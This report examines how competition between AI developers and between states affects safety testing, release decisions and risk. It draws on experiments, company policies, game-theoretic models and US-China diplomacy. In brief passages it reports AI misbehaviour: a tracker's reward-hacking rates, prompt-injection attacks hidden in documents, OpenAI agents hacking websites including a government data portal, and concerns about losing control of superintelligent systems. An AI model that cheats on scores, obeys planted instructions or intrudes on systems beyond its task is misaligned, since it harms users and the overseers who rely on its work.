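This is not a good test of the theoretical prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding a company also changed the payments in each round and made the prompt longer. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

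The results on race position were mixed too. With no description of the executive in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described a risk-seeking executive, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suspect the order reversed because players that habitually choose Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead.

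### How far the results apply to real developers

People's tendency to copy a rival's last move is the human finding most likely to carry over. Experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas have often found similar behaviour, so the finding doesn't rest on this one exploratory analysis. The size of the effect is much less certain. The evidence that falling behind causes risk-taking is too weak to predict what a company that has lost its lead would do.

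Participants played for small stakes, a bonus of at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. People who ignore the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk of losing a few pounds might take that difference seriously if their company were at stake. But a prize worth billions could also tempt them to accept risks they would not take for £2.

The experiment also confined the harm from a setback to the player who suffered it, and a player who finished behind was completely safe. A serious AI accident could harm rivals and the public as well, and coming second would be no protection. When Han and colleagues examined a version of their game in which a setback also damages the rival, Unsafe play became more common if the prize was distant but changed little if it was close. The experiment could therefore understate how much risk developers would take, although paid volunteers might also be more careful if their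 choices could hurt someone else.

Participants made each decision alone and within two minutes. They had no safety staff, no regulator and no way to negotiate with their rival. Any of these could slow a real company down, but its executives also face pressure from investors and sales targets to move faster.

Participants also saw when their rival had chosen Unsafe. Real developers can see when a competitor releases a model but usually not which tests it skipped, so they would often be reacting to a guess. The experiment can't show whether better information would make developers race less, because every participant had a full view of the race.

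A stronger experiment would have a computer choose the rival's moves at random, to test whether those moves cause people to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that later versions should add monitoring, liability and binding commitments, to test whether any of these can stop one player's Unsafe choice from leading the other to choose Unsafe too.

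## How competition reaches testing, security and release decisions

Participants in the race experiments chose between Safe and Unsafe, but executives at a frontier developer seldom face such a clear choice. They set a launch date, approve a budget or reword a policy, and any of these decisions can weaken a safety check even if nobody intends it to.

Competition affects testing most directly through the launch date, because testing comes late in the process. Suppose a company plans to finish training a model on 1 March, test it for six weeks and release it in mid-April. If training runs four weeks late and a rival has just launched a better model, the company may keep its release date, which leaves testers two weeks. They will probably drop the slowest tests, and the staff who build safeguards will have little time to act on the results. The same time pressure gives the company reasons to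 postpone security work, let employees use the model before testing is finished, and treat an ambiguous result as a pass.

There is some public evidence for each of these steps, but it is much harder to show that competition caused them. Companies rarely publish their internal discussions, and a company without rivals might also cut tests to save money.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The launch of GPT-4o in 2024 is an early example of a fixed date. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, OpenAI reportedly sent out invitations for the launch while its safety team had little time to test the model. The invitations would have made a delay more embarrassing, though they don't prove that anyone skipped a test.

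On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that tests were less thorough and left less time to reduce risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

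These two figures may not measure the same thing. Six months could cover all the safety work on GPT-4, while "days" is the time individual testers had. GPT-4 was also a bigger step from its predecessor than many later releases. Still, eight sources is a lot for a claim of this kind, and some of them had done the testing themselves.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the pace of testing, saying that the company had "a good balance", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up.

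Automation could explain much of the reduction. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. But automated tests can't replace everything human testers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says these tests measure proxies for a dangerous ability. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model, take place only if the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, wants more evidence. TechBriefly reports that testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. A week-long test would miss anything that takes that long to find, unless automation speeds up the search.

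Automation also doesn't explain why staff would have less time to reduce the risks they found. Competition is a more natural explanation, and the press accounts point to rivals such as Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. But OpenAI has not cited competition as its reason, and lower spending on safety would also have left staff less time.

Frequent releases can also make slow tests less useful, even when companies run them in full. Anthropic (2026) describes supporting an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company can therefore complete all its planned tests and still have no reliable answer for the model it is about to release.

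### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a model card or system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That same week, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with every frontier release, so whether outsiders get a report depends on what OpenAI considers a frontier model.

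The report may have been late because Google needed more time to write up tests it had finished before the launch. A model that is weaker than those already on sale may also need little new testing. Competition could have contributed to the delay, since writing a detailed report takes time and gives rivals information about the model. Whatever the cause, customers were using Gemini 2.5 Pro before outside researchers could check Google's account of its safety.

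Some delay in disclosing risks is now part of company policy. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it concludes that a model it has started using internally poses significantly greater risks than its public ones, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of those risks. That is longer than the gap between some of the major releases in November 2026.

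### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a dangerous system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

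OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, strict filters mostly inconvenience honest customers. This argument works best when the two companies' models are nearly the same, and less well if OpenAI's is more capable or reaches far more people.

The promise to remain more protective would prevent the spiral in the Armstrong model, where teams keep undercutting each other on safety. But a company could keep this promise and still weaken its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's, so the least careful developer would set the minimum for every company with such a clause. The condition on overall risk may not help much, because several companies could each judge correctly that their own change adds little risk, even if the changes together add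 a lot.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The special conditions don't apply to this judgement, although OpenAI says it will publish its reasoning for major releases.

The clause shows that OpenAI had planned for a less careful rival, but not that it lowered a safeguard because of one. The shorter tests also predate the clause. Other parts of the same revision have little to do with rivals. For example, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the framework's main risks, a change highlighted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). OpenAI said the danger did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of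 billions of dollars in damage. It said it would manage persuasion through its other rules.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and required stricter safeguards for models that crossed them. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

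The original pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that every version had an exception for the behaviour of competitors. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them. Under version 3.0, it promises less and will do more if it has a clear lead or if its competitors do more too.

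Anthropic gives competition as a reason for the change. In the policy, it argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism. Firstpost reports that Anthropic mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

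Anthropic also gives three reasons besides rivals' speed. Tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Politicians have become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth than in safety. And some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

This is better evidence of competition's influence than the shortened tests at OpenAI, because Anthropic itself makes the connection. But a company that wants to avoid a burdensome promise also has an interest in blaming its rivals. And competition affected only what Anthropic promised for the future. Williams and Freund found that the company kept all its existing safeguards, and its policy says that the situation Anthropic fears "has not yet arisen".

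Anthropic replaced the pledge with three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, for now meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
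| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case, although the pressure to hurry is greatest there. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). That freedom is useful, but rivals can't rely on it when deciding whether to slow down themselves.

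Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the new policy but became more positive. They think a company should be honest about its constraints instead of maintaining a promise it won't fulfill. They also repeat an argument that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could force it to pause. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown governments that the company considered the danger serious, and a critical Risk Report will attract less attention than a pause would.

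### Postponed security and early internal use

Security is easy to postpone because customers don't see it until something goes wrong. Anthropic revised its security standard for more dangerous models on 14 May 2025 and put it into effect later that month. The standard already excluded some highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, and called this a minor revision. The timing suggests Anthropic may have adjusted the standard to what it could achieve before a launch. But dishonest employees with technical skill are among the hardest threats to stop, and Anthropic may instead have concluded that it had promised too much.

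Anthropic also postponed stronger protection in version 3.0. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, the fourth of which would protect a model's parameters from theft by hostile states. Anthropic now recommends roughly this level for the whole industry but doesn't commit to reaching it alone. It has started ambitious security research projects instead. Cost and technical difficulty partly explain this decision. RAND considers the fifth level "currently not possible" and says companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

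There is less evidence about internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". This implies that OpenAI has been evaluating those risks afterwards, but the recommendation doesn't identify a model or a date.

OpenAI's rules require tests for any AI agent that is a substantial advance, even if only employees will use it. But employees can use a model before some safeguards are ready, including those that stop users from making biological weapons, because the rules only require these before external release. A model rated "high" for AI self-improvement needs strong security, but the rules for that rating don't require extra safeguards against misbehaviour before employees can use it.

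Companies have employees use a new model early partly to speed up research and stay ahead of rivals. Early use can also reveal faults before the public encounters them, among a small group whom the company can monitor. This is less reassuring if the model has access to the code and computers that the company uses to build the next model.

### Safety thresholds that move

A company can also avoid a strict rule by changing when it applies. One of Anthropic's old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's potential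 for sabotage anyway.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The next threshold for AI research is much higher and requires compressing two years of progress into one. In April Anthropic clarified that this means overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. That probably raises the threshold further, because progress also depends on compute, so doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

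A company looks suspicious when it abandons a threshold just as its models approach it. Competition could be the reason, but so could the problem Anthropic described, that nobody could measure the threshold well. If Anthropic had wanted only to avoid the requirement, it could have declared that Opus 4.6 was clearly below the threshold and published nothing.

Looser rules sometimes make tests better. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. It had completed its latest round three days late and said the extra time had improved the results. However, the longer interval also allows a model to improve for longer between tests.

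### When competition rewards care

Customers have their own reasons to want safe models, especially when they let a model act on their behalf. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models' behaviour in 17 areas. One is reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, ranked first for resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

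These companies all face strong competition, so it can't be the only thing that determines how safe their models are. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when OpenAI's models do well. But the market mainly rewards safety that customers can notice. A business will soon notice if an assistant fakes its work, but is much less likely to notice weak protection against biological misuse. The tracker found that such protection fails under sustained attack.

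A refusal can also win customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Axios reports that Claude then rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. But OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours, so the department still had a supplier. App downloads are a poor guide to whether customers would pay more, or wait longer, for a better-tested model.

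Liability and reputation should make companies careful about accidents traceable to them, but these incentives can fail when a competitor is ahead. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. This happened even though aircraft makers know that a crash can cost them enormous sums and airlines are expert customers. AI developers have a much shorter history of accidents and lawsuits to learn from. Still, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed some of its work on Astra in August 2026 over concerns about cyberattacks.

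The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that a careful company can raise its rivals' standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but OpenAI acknowledged some of it in a footnote to its 2025 framework, writing that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. In another footnote, OpenAI credited Meta with helping to inspire its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

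Exceptions may spread in the same way. Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI introduced its own six months later. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases citing competitors. The order of events doesn't prove that the companies copied one another, since similar pressure could have led them to the same idea independently. But Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

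The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the best-known ratings of developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), each with a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

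No company scored above C− for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping extremely capable AI under control. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F in the December 2025 edition. The improvement is small and may only reflect differences in expert opinion between editions. The ratings also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive developer could score badly. External audits could provide better evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire safety auditors.

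Ratings like these can encourage companies to compete on safety, but a company can rank first just by doing better than its rivals. Anthropic kept the highest grade after dropping its pledge to pause, in an edition where the reviewers criticised its three closest rivals for similar retreats.

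## Rivalry between states and coalitions

A government can make every company under its laws follow the same safety rules, but no authority can make governments do so. Nobody can inspect a data centre in the United States or China without that country's consent, and a state that broke an agreement on AI would face only the penalties that other states chose to impose. Common rules, which work well in models of races between companies, are therefore much harder to establish between states.

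Governments also have more to fear from losing. A company that falls behind can try again with its next model, but a government may fear that a rival will use AI to coerce it or defeat it in war. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Governments have accepted serious dangers because of such fears. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of President Eisenhower, who authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, even though he knew this made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

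A government that sees itself as a competitor may also relax the rules on its own companies. In September 2026 President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### When the country that is behind takes a gamble

Stafford and his co-authors model two states racing to use a technology that would give a decisive advantage to the first to succeed. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, the technology always works and is completely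 safe.

As in the Armstrong model, a state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster and −e if its rival wins, where e is enmity. A state that is behind would like to wait until it knows more, but its rival might win first.

A simplified calculation shows how hostility affects this choice. Suppose the state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning, and otherwise it loses anyway. It should gamble if enmity is above these values:

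| Chance of winning by deploying now | Enmity above which the state gambles |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.91 |

In the full model the state can also hope to catch up, but whether it gambles still depends on both hostility and capability. A fairly capable state will gamble when hostility is moderate, while a weak one will gamble only against a rival it greatly fears. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might.

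The effect of a smaller gap therefore depends on enmity and on how capable the second state is. The second state waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. If it catches up, the race becomes more dangerous because both states deploy. But if enmity is high and the second state is capable, it is already gambling with technology it barely understands. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The leader may also take more risk when its rival is about to gamble, to win before the rival causes a disaster.

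Safety research can backfire in this model. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. If the chance is above about 20%, neither deploys while one is behind, and they use the weaker version if they draw level. Research that reduced the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would start deploying their most powerful version. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, who would deploy that version anyway.

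The model assumes that each state knows exactly how advanced the other is, which is rarely true, and that knowledge grows at the same rate however much a state spends. Stafford and colleagues warn other countries against concluding that they should help one side catch up or pull ahead, and think it may be better to reduce the hostility or persuade both sides not to deploy.

### Why two states may both take a bad bet

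*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies the moment when two states could each deploy AGI. It identifies a "suicide region", in which each state would rather deploy first than come second, even though it expects to be worse off than if neither had deployed.

For example, suppose AGI has an 80% chance of working safely and costs 1 to deploy. If it works, the first state gains 4 and the second gains nothing. If it fails, each state loses 20.

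- The state that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1.8.
- The state that comes second can expect −0.2 × 20 = −4.

Both results are bad, but coming second is worse. The expected loss from a disaster is 4 in both cases, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Each state will therefore deploy first if the prize is worth more than 1.25, although deployment only makes the state better off if the prize is worth more than 6.25. The suicide region is the range between these values. If a disaster cost each state 30 instead of 20, the lower limit would stay at 1.25 and the upper limit would rise to 8.75. The worse disaster would not deter either state, and it would widen the range of prizes for which both deploy at an expected loss.

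Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that didn't launch a first strike could expect to survive, because its enemy feared retaliation. The more destructive nuclear war became, the less sense it made to start one. But a state that refrains from deploying AGI has no such protection against a rival's AGI.

This result assumes that one state will deploy if the other doesn't. Without that assumption, the states would be in a stag hunt, because each would get 0 if both held back, which is better than −1.8. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can last if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race starts, while his describes a race already under way. The disagreement is about whether the United States and China could still stop each other, which can't be settled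 mathematically.

Sharing the prize would help even if they couldn't. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 44% of the prize would raise the point at which each state deploys from 1.25 to 11.25, where the expected benefits cover both countries' losses. But this would require a treaty, which would be at least as hard to enforce on the winner as a company's promise to share its profits. Tan also considers making the first state post a deposit, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 40, twice one state's loss from a disaster, and Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the disaster were global ruin.

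### The case for keeping ahead

Many people who worry about AI still want the United States and its allies to stay ahead. Safety work takes time, and only a country with a lead can spend that time without a rival overtaking it. If America were a year ahead, it could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still deploy it first. If it were one month ahead, the same six months of testing would let China deploy first. On this view, disaster would not be prevented if America slowed down unilaterally, because China would continue and might be less careful or use AI to strengthen authoritarian rule.

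Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues for a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. The coalition would use its advantage to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models while it has a significant lead applies similar reasoning to a single company.

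The argument is strongest if somebody will certainly build the technology and one side really is more careful. Suppose in Tan's example that one state's AGI has an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's has a 60% chance. If the careful state lets its rival deploy first, its expected loss from a disaster is 8 instead of 4, so it should deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing.

Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and considers it a trap. If each side believes it is the more careful one, both will hurry, and hurrying will make both less careful. He notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their speed by saying that their rivals were less trustworthy, though at most one of them can be running the safest company.

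The US administration uses a different version of the argument. On 20 November 2026, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead could help if better models find and fix security flaws before weaker ones can exploit them. But Bessent was not proposing to use the lead to gain time for caution. The day before, in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to be careful".

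### Using chip controls to lengthen the lead

The main American tool for staying ahead is export controls on advanced chips. A Chinese developer with fewer or slower chips must train smaller models, take longer or find more efficient methods. The United States tightened these controls substantially in 2022 and has changed them repeatedly since. It also depends on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the machines that chip factories need.

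In November 2026, the best chip that Nvidia could sell to China was the second-tier H200, and each sale required a licence. But a Chinese company could get around the limit by renting better chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on these data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so the rule's success will depend partly on how carefully American cloud providers check their customers.

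The controls are also meant to change over time. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. This would keep China behind while still giving Nvidia some sales. Officials in the administration disagree about how strict to be, and Bessent said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some chips.

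It is hard to say how much the controls have lengthened the American lead. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right, China is giving up better chips now to depend less on America later. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency in the long term. The controls could therefore work for several years and then become much less effective.

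### What can go wrong with a lead

A lead gives a country time for safety work, but its developers may speed up instead. An American lead over China also does little to reduce competition between American companies. Even if the United States were a year ahead, OpenAI could lose customers to Anthropic by delaying a model for three months. The government would have to impose a common rule on American companies to get them to use the lead for safety work, and the Trump administration has been reluctant to do so.

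Controls can also increase hostility. China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, greater enmity never makes a race safer. But controls reduce the second state's capability, which can discourage it from gambling. If controls cut its chance of winning by early deployment from 30% to 5%, the enmity needed for a gamble would rise from 0.25 to 0.67 in the simplified calculation. If the controls also raised the state's enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, it would stop gambling, but if they raised it to 0.7, it would still gamble.

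Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman raise a more basic objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If China's leaders believe this too, they have a strong reason to attack an American project before it succeeds. If the project avoided an attack, its builders might still lose control of the system, because anything powerful enough to defeat a major country would be very hard to control. If they kept control, a small group would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions used to justify a race are also reasons to avoid one. Both their objection and the case for racing are much weaker if AI brings only a moderate military advantage.

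In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. They say a state that tries should expect its rivals to disable its project, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would address the problem in Tan's model, because a state that held back could stop its rival from deploying.

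This deterrent would be less reliable than the nuclear one. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a state might not know that a rival's project was close to success, or might attack a harmless one by mistake. Developers could spread their work across many data centres or move it underground. A country whose data centres came under attack might retaliate with conventional or even nuclear weapons. A state that expected sabotage would also have a reason to finish its project sooner.

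Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In a November 2026 essay, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Deterrence between states would not solve that problem if one of them eventually built such a system.

### Is China racing for the same goal?

People who argue for staying ahead of China often assume that it is trying to build superintelligence first, but China's published policies give only limited support for this. The 2017 plan that set the 2030 leadership target covers AI in general, in areas ranging from industry to defence. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on putting AI to use, with targets of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these adoption targets with systems well short of superintelligence.

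Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to the development and risks of "general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term can mean either AGI or AI with many uses, so it is unclear how ambitious the leaders were being. Some companies are more explicit. DeepSeek says it is working towards AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company ultimately wanted to build superintelligence.

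Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to win a race to superintelligence. He worries that American claims about such a race could help start one. The policy documents fit his view fairly well, but they can't rule out a secret programme, and China could change course if its leaders became convinced that a decisive advantage was within reach.

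China can be a dangerous competitor without sharing this goal. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The pursuit of speed could lead both countries to deploy unreliable military systems even if neither was trying to build superintelligence. China is also gathering its own partners. Asia Times reported that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

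Each side must act on its own estimate of the other, and governments have been wrong before, as when the Allies overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project. American leaders may accept risks to win a race that China has not entered, or they may underestimate China's effort and lose the lead they were counting on for safety.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Their governments then planned the first US-China talks on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

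At their Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said their purpose was to discuss risks and benefits.

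The channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack. For example, an AI agent built by an American company might break into a Chinese power network without being told to. China would see an intrusion from the United States and might retaliate. Such an agent is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called a hotline a possible "step in the right direction", but said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion was not deliberate.

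The channel's usefulness will also depend on details that the September announcements left open. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the same article, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. An official who needs several ministries' permission before replying would be little help during a fast-moving cyberattack.

On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This could help both find dangers earlier, and it requires less trust than a promise to slow down. Work by Stafford and colleagues suggests a risk with military systems, where a partial improvement in safety might persuade a government to deploy a system it had been holding back.

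Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. If so, this goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA reported that the new agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Without a shared text, the two militaries could disagree about which actions are "major" or how much a person must do to count as involved.

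Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits how quickly either country develops AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. He also thought Trump was more willing to hold talks because Trump was confident America was ahead. This favours keeping a lead, though it suggests that talks could become harder if China caught up. The presidents' next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

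## Why a race raises risk without being the catastrophe

A race between companies or states can make an AI catastrophe, such as an epidemic or a war, more likely, but the race does not harm anyone by itself. For AI to cause a catastrophe, a model must have a dangerous ability or a flaw, there must be a route from the model to the people or things it could damage, and the safeguards along that route must fail. Competition can make each of these more likely.

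A race raises the risk of catastrophe much as drought raises the risk of forest fires. Drought doesn't start the fires, but it dries the wood, so a spark that would have gone out in a wet year can burn down a forest.

### An invented example

Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious flaw, and that developers repair or withhold every model whose flaw they find. Long testing catches 90% of the flaws and short testing catches 60%. These figures are invented. With long testing, 1% of new models reach the public with a serious flaw (10% × 10%), compared with 4% with short testing (10% × 40%).

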